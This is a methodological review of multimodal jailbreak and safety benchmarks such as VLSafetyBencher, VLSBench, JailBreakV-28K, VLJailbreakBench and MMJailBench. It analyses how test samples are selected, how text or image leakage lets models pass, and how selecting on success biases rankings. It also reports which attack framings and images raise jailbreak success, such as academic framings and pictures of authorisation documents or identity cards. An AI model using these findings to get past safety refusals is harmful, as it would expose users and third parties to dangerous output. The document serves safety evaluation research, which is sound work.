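| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Most successful for each seed request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Keeping the prompts with the highest overall attack success reduced the number of distinguishable model pairs from 39 to 32 out of 45, because most of the ten models then failed most prompts. Selecting prompts from each seed request in turn gave up some attack success but kept 38 pairs distinguishable and covered every request.

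VLSafetyBencher's selection agent raised both attack success and the differences between models. The contrast with *Jailbreak Distillation* is probably due to their different starting points. Without selection, VLSafetyBencher's samples succeeded about 21% of the time, so samples that succeed more often also tend to divide the models more evenly. The random prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation* already succeeded more than half the time, so raising the success rate further made the split less even.

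Telling models apart conflicted with keeping attack success high when VLSafetyBencher used its scores to update MLLMGuard, an older benchmark. Replacing the worst-scoring fifth of MLLMGuard's samples increased the differences between models but lowered average attack success from 34.3% to 32.4%. The paper attributes this to the original samples, many of which were harmful but told models apart poorly.

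How much weight a filter should give to harmfulness depends on the purpose. Ranking models requires samples that work on some models but not others. A developer repairing a model needs the attacks that work on it, even if they also work on every competitor, and would do better to give harmfulness more weight or keep universal jailbreaks in a separate set.

### How much selection improves the test set

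The developers compared their test set with several others on the same four measures. The mean deviation is the average distance between each model's attack success rate and the average for all models. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. AutoBencher, another automated system, searches for samples with high attack success.

| Test set | Mean attack success | Mean deviation | Diversity | Gap |
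|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafetyBencher | 39.16 | 15.03 | 83.10 | 69.97 |
| AutoBencher | 39.32 | 7.63 | 78.99 | 50.33 |
| MLLMGuard | 34.32 | 6.73 | 82.64 | 46.38 |
| SafeBench | 22.81 | 8.32 | 82.05 | 54.30 |
| VLSafetyBencher without selection | 20.76 | 5.18 | 82.76 | 40.37 |

The developers list SafeBench as a manually built benchmark, but according to *SafeBench*, an automatic pipeline produced its 2,300 text-image pairs, with language models choosing the risk scenarios and writing the requests. The comparison is therefore not between human and automated work.

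The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. Without the selection agent, VLSafetyBencher does worse than SafeBench and MLLMGuard on every measure except diversity. Its advantage therefore depends on selecting good samples from a pool that is unremarkable on average. The other agents matter less. Without augmentation, the mean deviation falls to 11.73 and mean attack success to 30.15. When the generation agent doesn't account for how text and image relate, they fall to 12.94 and 33.28, probably because the written question then reveals the danger.

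The selection agent can also improve other people's data. When the developers replaced the worst half of SafeBench, its mean deviation rose from 8.32 to 10.58 and its mean attack success from 22.81% to 31.76%.

These results are less impressive than they look because the quality measures largely match what the filter optimises, an advantage that SafeBench and MLLMGuard did not have. The diversity measure is the average of the filter's own diversity scores, and mean attack success is almost the same quantity as harmfulness, which makes up 30% of the filter's total score.

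The mean deviation is better evidence than separability, which can be high even when models have similar success rates, as the example with models A to D showed. Success rates differ only if the same models tend to fail on many samples, so the rise from 5.18 to 15.03 reflects consistent differences between the models.

The 70-point gap in attack success rates is more fragile because it depends on only two of the 35 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 (2.2%) and InstructBLIP (72.2%), a much older open model. Among the 20 models with published results, leaving out InstructBLIP would shrink the gap to 55 points.

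Diversity scores stayed between 82.66 and 83.14 in all the ablations, and the developers found that giving the diversity criterion more weight had little effect. Either the pool was already varied or, as with the average similarity scores discussed earlier, the measure barely changes when samples are repetitive. Either way, the criterion seems to contribute little to the final set.

### Were the ranked models also used for selection?

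The experimental setup for VLSafetyBencher lists 35 evaluated models but does not hold any out. The models in the final ranking may therefore also have been used to select the test samples.

Even so, chance alone could not have produced the large differences. If all 35 models were equally safe and failed independently, choosing 4,000 samples that half of them fail would give every model a success rate near 50%, with a mean deviation of only about 0.6 points. The measured deviation is 15 points, so most of it must come from real differences in how the models respond to these samples. But samples that split these 35 models may not split newer ones as well, and a model added later is tested on samples chosen for other models' weaknesses.

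*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) avoided this problem in a text-only benchmark with a similar weighted score. It used one group of models to guide sample generation, another to score samples for selection, and a third for the final ranking. In the third group, 94.2% of model pairs differed in safety by more than one percentage point on the selected samples, compared with 85.2% on randomly chosen ones. Selection therefore helps distinguish models that were not used in it, although the improvement is modest because random samples already distinguished most pairs.

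Deniz and colleagues gave separability the highest weight, but choosing samples by difficulty alone reached 93.2%. This suggests that a simpler filter would have done nearly as well on their data.

Two people also checked 200 of the safety samples, and both agreed with the automatic label in 93.5% of cases. None of VLSafetyBencher's four measures can replace such a check, because even harmless or unanswerable samples could separate models that refuse readily from models that don't.

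### Does the agent find the best possible set?

VLSafetyBencher's agent chooses one sample at a time, which does not guarantee the best possible set. How much diversity a sample adds depends on what the agent has already chosen, so an early choice can make later ones less useful. The VLSafetyBencher paper states that this method reaches a "global optimum", meaning the best possible set. That would be true if every sample had a fixed score, because the 4,000 highest scores would then give the highest total.

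For example, a filter might have to keep two of three cake requests. Their fixed scores, which combine separability and harmfulness, are 0.65 for chocolate-orange cake and 0.62 each for chocolate cake and orange cake. The embedding distance is 0.3 between chocolate-orange cake and each of the others, and 0.9 between chocolate cake and orange cake. For simplicity, diversity is just the embedding distance, with a weight of 0.2, and the first choice gets no diversity score.

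The filter first picks chocolate-orange cake because it has the highest individual score, 0.65. Adding either chocolate cake or orange cake then contributes 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.68, for a total of 1.33. Picking chocolate cake and orange cake together would have given a higher total of 0.62 + 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.42.

Computer scientists call this method greedy selection because it always takes the largest immediate gain. Deniz and colleagues also use it, but only because their version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

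Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if two conditions hold (Smola, 2026, *Submodular Benchmark Selection*). Adding an item must never lower the total score, and the gain from adding any given item must shrink or stay the same as the set grows.

In practice, the false claim may do little harm. Smola found that, on real benchmark data, greedy selection came much closer to the optimum than the guarantee requires. In VLSafetyBencher, diversity has the smallest weight and varies little, so the chosen set is probably close to the 4,000 samples with the highest fixed scores.

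Developers can also test how much early choices affect the final selection. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which used greedy selection to choose among 12 robotics-related benchmarks, acknowledges that the method "carries no optimality guarantee". It tested the method by forcing different benchmarks to be picked first and letting the selection continue. Three of the four core benchmarks were still selected even when the first pick was one the method would normally reject. A similar test on VLSafetyBencher could compare the model rankings produced by different starting samples.

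### What the filtering costs

The developers report that building the benchmark cost $1.34 in total, all for calls to DeepSeek-V3, and say that manually labelled datasets often cost hundreds of dollars or more. But their total excludes the 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs they used for their experiments. If all 16 were busy for the full 7.57 days, the experiments took about 2,900 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2,900, more than 2,000 times the published figure.

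The selection agent increases VLSafetyBencher's construction time from 3.1 to 7.6 days, presumably because many models have to answer each candidate and three judges have to assess the answers. VLSafetyBencher saves months of human work, but it may not be cheaper than labelling a small set by hand.

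## Does the image matter, or does the text give the danger away?

A test case can pass all of these filters even though its picture contributes nothing. Suppose the model trained to refuse help with chocolate cake is given a photo of one and asked, "How do I bake this chocolate cake?" It can refuse without looking at the photo, because the question mentions the cake. If the question is "How do I make this?", the model has to recognise the cake in the photo before it can refuse.

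The more explicit question has text leakage, meaning that its wording already reveals the danger that only the image was meant to show. A model can then do well on a multimodal safety test by reading the text alone. VLSafetyBencher tries to prevent this by writing questions that need the image, but many older test sets have no such safeguard.

### How common is text leakage?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, measured text leakage by showing a judge model the same cases with and without their images. Let *J*(*T*, *I*) be the judge's verdict on a text and image together, and *J*(*T*) its verdict on the text alone. An unsafe pair has text leakage if

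$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

The team tested four sets with the guard model Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge, then with GPT-4o. SafeBench here is a set of 500 requests that also appear as written words in images, not the 2,300-pair set of the same name discussed earlier. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge labeled unsafe, and the percentage it labeled unsafe both as a pair and as text alone.

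| Test set | Llama Guard: pair | Pair and text alone | Gap | GPT-4o: pair | Pair and text alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 | 0.40 | 75.15 | 70.20 | 4.95 |
| JailBreakV (plain requests) | 65.36 | 65.00 | 0.36 | 89.64 | 86.07 | 3.57 |
| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91 | 30.00 | 0.91 | 56.36 | 52.00 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 | 0.27 | 99.55 | 99.55 | 0 |

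With Llama Guard, every gap is below one percentage point. Given the set sizes, the gaps amount to about seven pairs out of 2,000.

However, Llama Guard's small gaps are weak evidence, because a judge that ignored images would also find no gap, and Llama Guard nearly does ignore them. When Hu and colleagues later tested it on 100 unsafe answers to questions without text leakage, it classified only five as unsafe.

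GPT-4o is a better judge for this purpose, since it recognised 84 of the same 100 answers. The gaps it found were larger but still below five points. In three of the sets, 4% to 8% of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled unsafe depended on the image for that label, and in VLSafe none did. Leakage was therefore common in these sets, though less complete than it appears from the Llama Guard figures.

The choice of text also matters. The team took the plain seed requests from JailBreakV instead of the reworded attacks, so the text was bound to reveal the danger. The SafeBench result is harder to explain, because the paper's comparison of benchmarks lists SafeBench among the sets with safe text. Perhaps the team paired the images with the original requests instead of the neutral wording that normally accompanies them.

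### Can a model pass by learning from text alone?

If the text alone reveals the danger, safety training without images should be enough to pass the test. Hu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text requests with models fine-tuned on a similar number of image-text pairs. They also compared preference training on about 30,000 image-text examples with preference training on the same kind of data with the images removed.

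The table shows the percentage of safe answers on SafeBench, where leakage is common, and on VLSBench, which the team built to avoid leakage. On VLSBench, an answer counts as safe if it refuses the request or warns about the danger.

| Model | Added safety training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.61 | 6.60 |
| | Fine-tuning on text | 96.40 | 13.99 |
| | Fine-tuning on image-text pairs | 99.20 | 21.26 |
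| | Preference training on text | 90.60 | 13.99 |
| | Preference training on image-text pairs | 96.60 | 27.01 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.20 | 13.77 |
| | Fine-tuning on text | 98.80 | 67.42 |
| | Fine-tuning on image-text pairs | 100 | 78.39 |

On SafeBench, fine-tuning LLaVA on text alone was almost as good as using image-text pairs. On VLSBench, text-only training did worse for both models, so looking only at the SafeBench result could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that multimodal safety training is unnecessary.

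The two versions of preference training provide the best evidence that images matter in training, because they differ mainly in whether the model saw the images. Including the images raised LLaVA's score on VLSBench from 13.99% to 27.01%. The fine-tuning comparison is less clear because the two datasets also contain different requests and answers.

Text-only training still helped on VLSBench. It gave Qwen2-VL about five-sixths of the improvement that image-text pairs did, and LLaVA-1.5-7B about half. Qwen2-VL, the stronger model, was evidently better at applying what it had learned from text to dangers in pictures.

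Part of the advantage of training on image-text pairs may also have little to do with images. Hu and colleagues tested the same models on MM-SafetyBench, including a version without pictures. Even without pictures, Qwen2-VL gave safe answers 97% of the time after training on image-text pairs and 71% after training on text. The image-text data may have taught it to be more cautious. VLSBench can't distinguish caution from understanding because it has no harmless cases, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

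### Building questions that need the image

To build VLSBench, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write image descriptions and harmful questions from a list of dangerous objects and situations, and had Qwen2-VL-72B write questions about images from existing datasets. GPT-4o then reworded the questions so that they no longer revealed what was in the image. It also discarded any that were still harmful on their own or had lost their original meaning.

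Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the missing images. Qwen2-VL checked each image against its description and, if they didn't match, revised the instructions and tried again, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o then removed pairs that didn't match or weren't dangerous. The researchers and three data labellers checked that each question was harmless by itself and fitted its image. This left 2,241 pairs with 1,957 different images, about 63% of them AI-generated.

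GPT-4o also judged the models' answers and was one of the models tested, so any blind spot it has could affect both the data and the scores. When the team compared its ratings with people's on 200 of its own answers, GPT-4o rated 81.5% unsafe and people rated 77% unsafe, a modest difference.

In the original test, GPT-4o gave safe answers to 21.43% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.78% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94.74%. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 11 newer models in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse in 8.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18.2%, GLM-5V-Turbo in 56.8% and AdaReasoner, a small open model trained to use tools, in 70.3%. They used a different judge, so small differences from the 2024 scores mean little, but GPT models have clearly improved. Newer models aren't always safer, though, since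 Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 20.8% of cases, more than twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

### When the image gives the danger away

Even when the text doesn't reveal the danger, a model may not need to combine text and image. Many VLSBench pictures show weapons, drugs or other obvious dangers, so a model could score well by refusing every question about such a picture. It would then also refuse harmless requests, such as a worried parent asking it to identify a syringe.

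In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that images alone predicted the labels in five public test sets. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A simple classifier using only coarse colour statistics reached 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.0 on MMSafeAware. The safe and unsafe images in these sets differ so much in appearance that a program can separate them without recognising any objects.

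Pairing each image with both a harmless and a harmful request prevents a classifier from telling them apart by the image alone, but can let the text give the answer away again. On 198 such images, a classifier given a plain grey picture instead of the photo still reached an AUROC of 0.9645. Removing every pair that contained a word from an 80-word list of hazards barely reduced this leakage.

To solve this, the team paired each of two scenes with each of two requests. In the cake example, the scenes could be a chocolate cake and a loaf of bread, and the requests "Describe this" and "How do I make this?"

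| | "Describe this" | "How do I make this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a loaf of bread | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photo of a chocolate cake | Allowed | Forbidden |

A program given only the photo can't distinguish the two cake cases, and one given only the text can't distinguish the two "make" cases, so each can pick out the unsafe case in at most half of the groups. A simple classifier given Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states after the model had processed both text and image ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. The model's internal states therefore contained the information needed to recognise the danger, but the model may not use it when answering.

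Even an image's dimensions can reveal its safety label. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that unsafe images were usually larger than safe ones in the chat part of the MSSBench test set. A rule that labeled an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, four did worse than this rule, two tied with it, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%.

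The commercial models did not necessarily rely on image size. On a smaller selection where the rule was no better than chance, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, the same as before. But the original scores could not have ruled out the shortcut. Taking safe and unsafe images from different sources, or making them with different generators, risks creating a similar shortcut.

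Text leakage also persists in newer datasets. On HoliSafe, one of the benchmarks Takehi and colleagues used, the best of 14 open models reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the image removed. According to Barrios and Barrios, ranking HoliSafe pairs by the request alone worked about as well as ranking them by the scene.

### Does removing the image change the answer?

A more direct test is to remove the image, as Hu and colleagues did for 200 VLSBench questions. Without it, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, while InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 12.5%. The text alone was supposed to be harmless, so it is unclear why Qwen2-VL's answers would become more cautious. The model may have replied that it couldn't see a picture, and the judge may have counted this as a refusal.

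The effect is clearer when a safe answer has to mention a specific danger. In *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a user with innocent aims is about to do something risky, such as cutting tomatoes on a board used earlier for raw chicken without having confirmed that it is clean. An answer counts as safe only if it deals with the risk, so a vague warning or refusal isn't enough. Removing the images lowered the share of safe answers for all 16 models, by up to 41.4 percentage points.

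Deng and colleagues also replaced the images with human-written descriptions. This raised the share of safe answers above the original level for 14 models, including a 30.6-point gain for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while GPT-6 Sol matched its original score. Many models could evidently respond safely to the danger but did not detect it in the image. The descriptions may also have made the task easier by leaving out irrelevant details, which would be a mild form of text leakage.

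Captions help only if they mention the danger. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested three models on a set in which the risk often lies in small visual details. Two did no better with captions than with images, and the third gained only about 4.75 points. This contradicts *VLSBench*'s claim that models are safer with captions, but the evidence for that claim was already mixed. Captions raised Qwen2-VL's share of safe answers from 16.0% to 22.5%, but lowered InternVL's from 17.0% to 11.5%.

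*EviSafe* (2026) proposes a stricter test that replaces only the dangerous part. Its labels record whether the risk comes from the text, words in the image, an object or scene, or a combination, so an evaluator knows which part to change. If the evaluator swaps the photo of the cake for one of bread and the model still refuses to explain how to make it, the refusal did not depend on the cake.

### Do pictures make text attacks stronger?

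In the tests above, the image supplied information that the text lacked. A picture might also make a model more likely to answer an openly harmful request. Hu and colleagues' definition counts this kind of request as text leakage, because the judge labels the input unsafe with or without the picture. But the picture could still change how the model under test responds, which the definition doesn't cover.

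The JailBreakV-28K results suggest that the image makes little difference. Across the ten open models that Luo and colleagues tested, their text attacks succeeded on average 54% of the time with ordinary photographs, 57% with random noise, 57% with a blank image and 58% with a generated picture on the topic of the request.

But these texts were the ones that worked best on text-only models, out of 89,940 candidates, so a picture could add little. The same texts succeeded 68.7% of the time without any picture on text-only models similar to those inside the multimodal ones.

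The selection also affects the paper's conclusion that text attacks are more effective than image attacks. No image attack succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model, while the text attacks averaged over 50%. But the text attacks were the best 6% of a large pool, and the image attacks were not selected this way.

### Testing text and image separately

To separate the effects of text and image, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, varied them independently. They started with 272 harmful requests and combined each with:

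- six framings, which change the wording around a request but not its aim, for example by presenting it as an academic question;
- five kinds of relevant picture, which show a danger, a work scene, a professional, an identity card or an authorisation document;
- two carriers, meaning that the instructions appear either as typed text or as words in an image.

All combinations make 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases. Each request appears 60 times, so with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the cases would estimate an overall attack success rate only about as precisely as 535 independent ones. The design is much better suited to comparing framings or pictures.

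Attack success rates for the 16 models ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 8.96% and Gemini 3 Flash 30.50%. GPT-5 also judged the answers and could have favoured its own, but its scores agreed closely with those of human experts. When the study appeared in August 2026, several of these models already had successors.

Framing mattered most. Averaged over all models, the most effective framing had a success rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the least effective one. The difference was 90.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.8 for GPT-5. By contrast, switching between the five kinds of relevant picture changed a model's success rate by at most 11.3 points.

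This comparison understates the effect of images because it leaves out cases without a relevant image. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the requests with irrelevant images and with no image.

| Picture | Attack success rate | Change from no picture |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 |
| Identity card | 45.24% | +10.47 |
| Work scene | 44.87% | +10.10 |
| Professional | 43.60% | +8.83 |
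| Danger | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
| Random noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Nature | 35.49% | +0.72 |
| None | 34.77% | 0 |

Relevant pictures raised the success rate by 8 to 13 points, while irrelevant ones raised it by about 2 points or less. A picture's content can therefore weaken a model's refusals even when the request is already explicit. A blank image had a small average effect because it made some models stricter and others looser, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a blank image can shift refusals considerably.

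Wang and colleagues suggest that documents and identity cards work best because they make a request look legitimate. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that relevant pictures matter. In their results for each model, authorisation documents had the highest success rate for only eight of the 16 models, and Gemini 3 Flash was least vulnerable to them. Documents and identity cards also contain readable words, so part of their effect may come from those words.

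Attacks succeeded more often with typed instructions (50.70%) than with the same instructions shown as an image (40.59%), which goes against the common explanation that models refuse less when a request appears in an image. Some of the image attacks failed because the model misunderstood the task, but excluding those cases only raised the image success rate to 42.34%.

*VisualLeakBench* (2026) found a similar difference in a small test of whether models reveal personal data. Gemini 3 Flash revealed the data in 89.6% of cases when it was in plain text and 60.6% when it was in an image. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 66.7% and 38.2%. The plain-text test had only 48 cases, so its rates are imprecise. In *MMJailBench*, the effect of putting instructions in an image instead of typing them also depended heavily on the model. Success rates for the two formats differed by 50.5 percentage points for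 LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

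## What happens when samples are kept because they broke a model?

JailBreakV-28K's text attacks looked strong partly because Luo and colleagues kept only the best 6% of a large pool. Selection on success here means keeping samples that have already jailbroken a model. It finds strong attacks, but it also keeps attacks that succeeded by luck, and success rates on the kept samples don't show how often a model fails in general.

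### Two datasets built this way

For JailBreakV-28K, Luo and colleagues ran each of 89,940 text prompts on eight language models and used the guard model Llama Guard to judge the roughly 720,000 answers. They kept the 5,000 prompts that broke the most models. On average, these prompts succeeded on about five of the eight models (64.4%), and the success rate for each model ranged from 38.6% on Qwen1.5-7B to 92.7% on Vicuna-7B.

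In *VLJailbreakBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues filtered the samples for each request separately. Google's Gemini wrote 920 harmful requests, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 removed the harmless ones, which left 916. An automated attack then produced several text-image samples per request. For the base set, the team kept one sample that had jailbroken LLaVA-1.5, choosing at random if several had. For the harder challenge set, it kept three samples per request, with GPT-4o mini as the target model. If no sample succeeded, the team kept a random one, so requests didn't drop out just because the attack had failed.

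One base sample and three challenge samples per request would make 3,664 samples, but the published total is 3,654. The category sizes listed for the challenge set add up to 2,738, ten fewer than the 2,748 expected at three per request.

JailBreakV's ranking does not ensure that every request stays in the set. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, by Zhang and colleagues, a similar ranking dropped some of the seed requests.

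### Why a second try gives a lower score

Model outputs are usually partly random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Suppose a pool has 100 strong prompts that succeed 60% of the time and 900 weak ones that succeed 5% of the time, for an average success rate of 10.5%. A filter tries each prompt once and keeps the ones that succeed.

| | Strong prompts | Weak prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
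| In the pool | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Succeed on the first try and stay in | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Expected to succeed again on a second try | 36 | 2.25 | 38.25 |

The kept set scores 100% because the filter removed every failure. On a second try, it scores 38.25 out of 105, or about 36%. The model and the prompts are the same, but 45 of the 105 kept prompts were weak ones that succeeded by chance the first time.

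The size of the drop depends on how much the prompts differ. A prompt with success chance *p* passes the filter with probability *p* and then succeeds again with probability *p*. If *m* is the average chance in the pool and *v* is the variance of those chances, the expected rate on the second try is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\frac{m^2+v}{m}=m+\frac{v}{m}$$

In the example, *m* is 0.105 and *v* is about 0.027, which gives 0.36. If every prompt had the same 10.5% chance of working, *v* would be 0 and the kept set's success rate would fall back to 10.5%. If 10.5% of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 100%.

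Real prompts fall somewhere in between. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Most requests were stable because the models refused them every time. Within each model, requests that drew more compliance were also less stable, and selecting for success would keep those requests.

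A set filtered at a high temperature should also lose more of its score on a second try, because more requests succeed only occasionally at high temperatures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeatedly sampled Llama 2's answers to 100 harmful requests. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked began to succeed occasionally.

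Luck matters more when a pipeline tries many samples per request and keeps one success, as VLJailbreakBench's did. If each of ten samples has an independent 5% chance of breaking the model, the filter finds a success for about 40% of requests, but each sample it keeps still has only a 5% chance of working again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 the same 50 plain requests 100 times each. Their judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, compared with none on a single try, though selecting among so many answers also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

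### What the absolute rate means

The attack success rate for the kept samples can be far from the rate for the whole pool. JailBreakV kept 5.6% of its candidates. The pool's average rate on the eight selection models would be 3.6% if the rejected prompts never worked, and 64.4% if they worked as often as the kept ones. The paper doesn't report the pool's actual rate.

VLJailbreakBench's two sets cover the same 916 requests, so comparing them shows how much the choice of samples matters. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models tested, all from early 2025 or earlier.

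| Model | Base set (victim: LLaVA-1.5) | Challenge set (victim: GPT-4o mini) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.97% | 47.95% | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% | 39.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.85% | 50.22% | 35.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% | 21.5 |
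| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% | 13.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on about 1 in 92 base samples and 1 in 5 challenge samples. Neither figure measures its general failure rate on these requests. The difference comes partly from the attack, because a stronger model wrote the challenge samples.

GPT-4o mini's 72.21% is below 100% even though the team filtered the challenge set against it. Some samples are in the set only because the team found no better ones, and others may have failed when the team tried them again. The published results don't separate the two causes.

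### Rankings that include the selection models

Keeping prompts because they broke a particular model can also make that model look less safe than its rivals. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10.5% of the example pool, and A's failures don't predict B's. If A's answers decide which prompts to keep, then in a fresh test A fails on 36% of the kept prompts and B on 10.5%. A ranking based on those prompts would put B well ahead, although the two models are equally safe on the full pool.

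With a rule like JailBreakV's, a model's vote can never lower its own recorded attack success rate. For each prompt, let *R* be the number of other models it broke, and let *f* be 1 if it broke model A and 0 if it didn't. Let *S* be the 5,000 prompts kept with A's vote and *T* the 5,000 kept without it. No other 5,000 prompts have a higher total of *R* + *f* than *S*, or a higher total of *R* than *T*, so

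$$\sum_S (R+f)\ge\sum_T (R+f)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_T R\ge\sum_S R$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves

$$\sum_S f\ge\sum_T f$$

Model A's vote therefore raises the number of kept prompts that broke A, or leaves it unchanged. This holds only for the answers used in the selection. On new answers from A, the effect is usually smaller and its direction is uncertain.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a similar result for ability tests that keep the questions few models can answer, and measures the penalty. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model scored 4.07 percentage points lower if it was one of eight models used to select the tasks, but only 0.39 points lower if it was one of 96. When Li scored the models on a reformatted version of the tasks that was not used for selection, the penalty with eight selection models fell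 to 1.24 points.

Related models can also score worse. When one family held four of the eight places, its other models scored 0.66 points worse, relative to similar models from unaffected families, than when it held one place. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warned that filtering with one model can be unfair to others built on the same pretrained model.

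For jailbreaks, the effect on related models also seems small. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their *Jailbreak Distillation* set without the Llama models among their four selection models, and then without the Gemma model. Attack success fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points on four related models that had not been used for selection, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. All four drops are in the direction expected from Li's results, but each amounts to at most eight of 500 prompts.

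The penalty may be much larger for the victim, especially when there is only one. In VLJailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B tied on the base set. On the challenge set, where GPT-4o mini was the victim, its attack success rate was 22 points higher than Llama's and the highest of any model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had helped write the challenge samples, had the next-largest rise. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the attack also adapted its samples to GPT-4o mini while writing them. In either case, GPT-4o mini's last place shouldn't count as evidence that it was the least safe model. The base set is a fairer comparison because its victim, LLaVA-1.5, is not in the ranking, although the related LLaVA-OneVision is.

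### How test sets age

A published test set becomes less informative once developers train on it, whether deliberately or because its prompts end up in their training data. Keeping only successful prompts makes this worse by concentrating the test on a few known attacks. Suppose a developer trains the model in the example to refuse the 105 kept prompts every time, without affecting any others. The attack success rate on the test set drops to 0%, but the remaining 40 strong prompts and 855 weak ones succeed as often as before. Across the original pool, the success rate falls only from 10.5% to 6.7%.

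Training on known attacks usually helps against some new ones, but it is hard to measure how much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points.

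Young suggests that the guard models may have seen the public prompts in training, but the comparison can't establish this. The new prompts may have been harder, since many disguised requests as business or research. The two groups also had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The public group appears to include 500 harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. A guard model that rarely blocked anything would therefore do much better on the public group, even if it had seen neither group in training.

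A model can also learn to recognise the style of known attacks without getting better at recognising harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open models on harmful text requests, both as written and reworded by known jailbreak methods. Three gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The paper lists recognition of the jailbreak's form as one possible reason, along with real robustness, failure to understand the reworded request, and errors by the judges. A model that has only learned to recognise known forms would still be vulnerable to a jailbreak in a new form.

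### Why researchers filter on success anyway

Most candidate prompts may be dead samples, which fail on every model and so can't reveal a weakness or distinguish one model from another. Testing them still costs money. Luo and colleagues tested the kept prompts with four images each on ten multimodal models, which required 200,000 answers. Testing all 89,940 candidates the same way would have required about 3.6 million.

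Filtering also helps developers who are looking for failures to fix. In the retry example, they would find about one successful jailbreak per 9.5 answers in the full pool and one per 2.7 in the kept set. They need plenty of real failures for this work and can do without an unbiased success rate.

Prompts that work on the selection models often work on other models too. The prompts JailBreakV kept succeeded 59.7%, 74.8% and 84.0% of the time on three language models not used for selection. The average was 72.8%, compared with 64.4% on the eight selection models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, the most successful prompts also beat randomly chosen ones on models not used for selection, so the filter was not just keeping prompts that had succeeded by luck.

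### Measuring fairly after filtering

The simplest remedy is to rank only held-out models, which played no part in generating or selecting the data. If a selection model has to appear in the results, Li recommends reporting it and any closely related models separately, and naming every model on the selection panel. A larger panel also helps, because each model then has less influence on which samples are kept.

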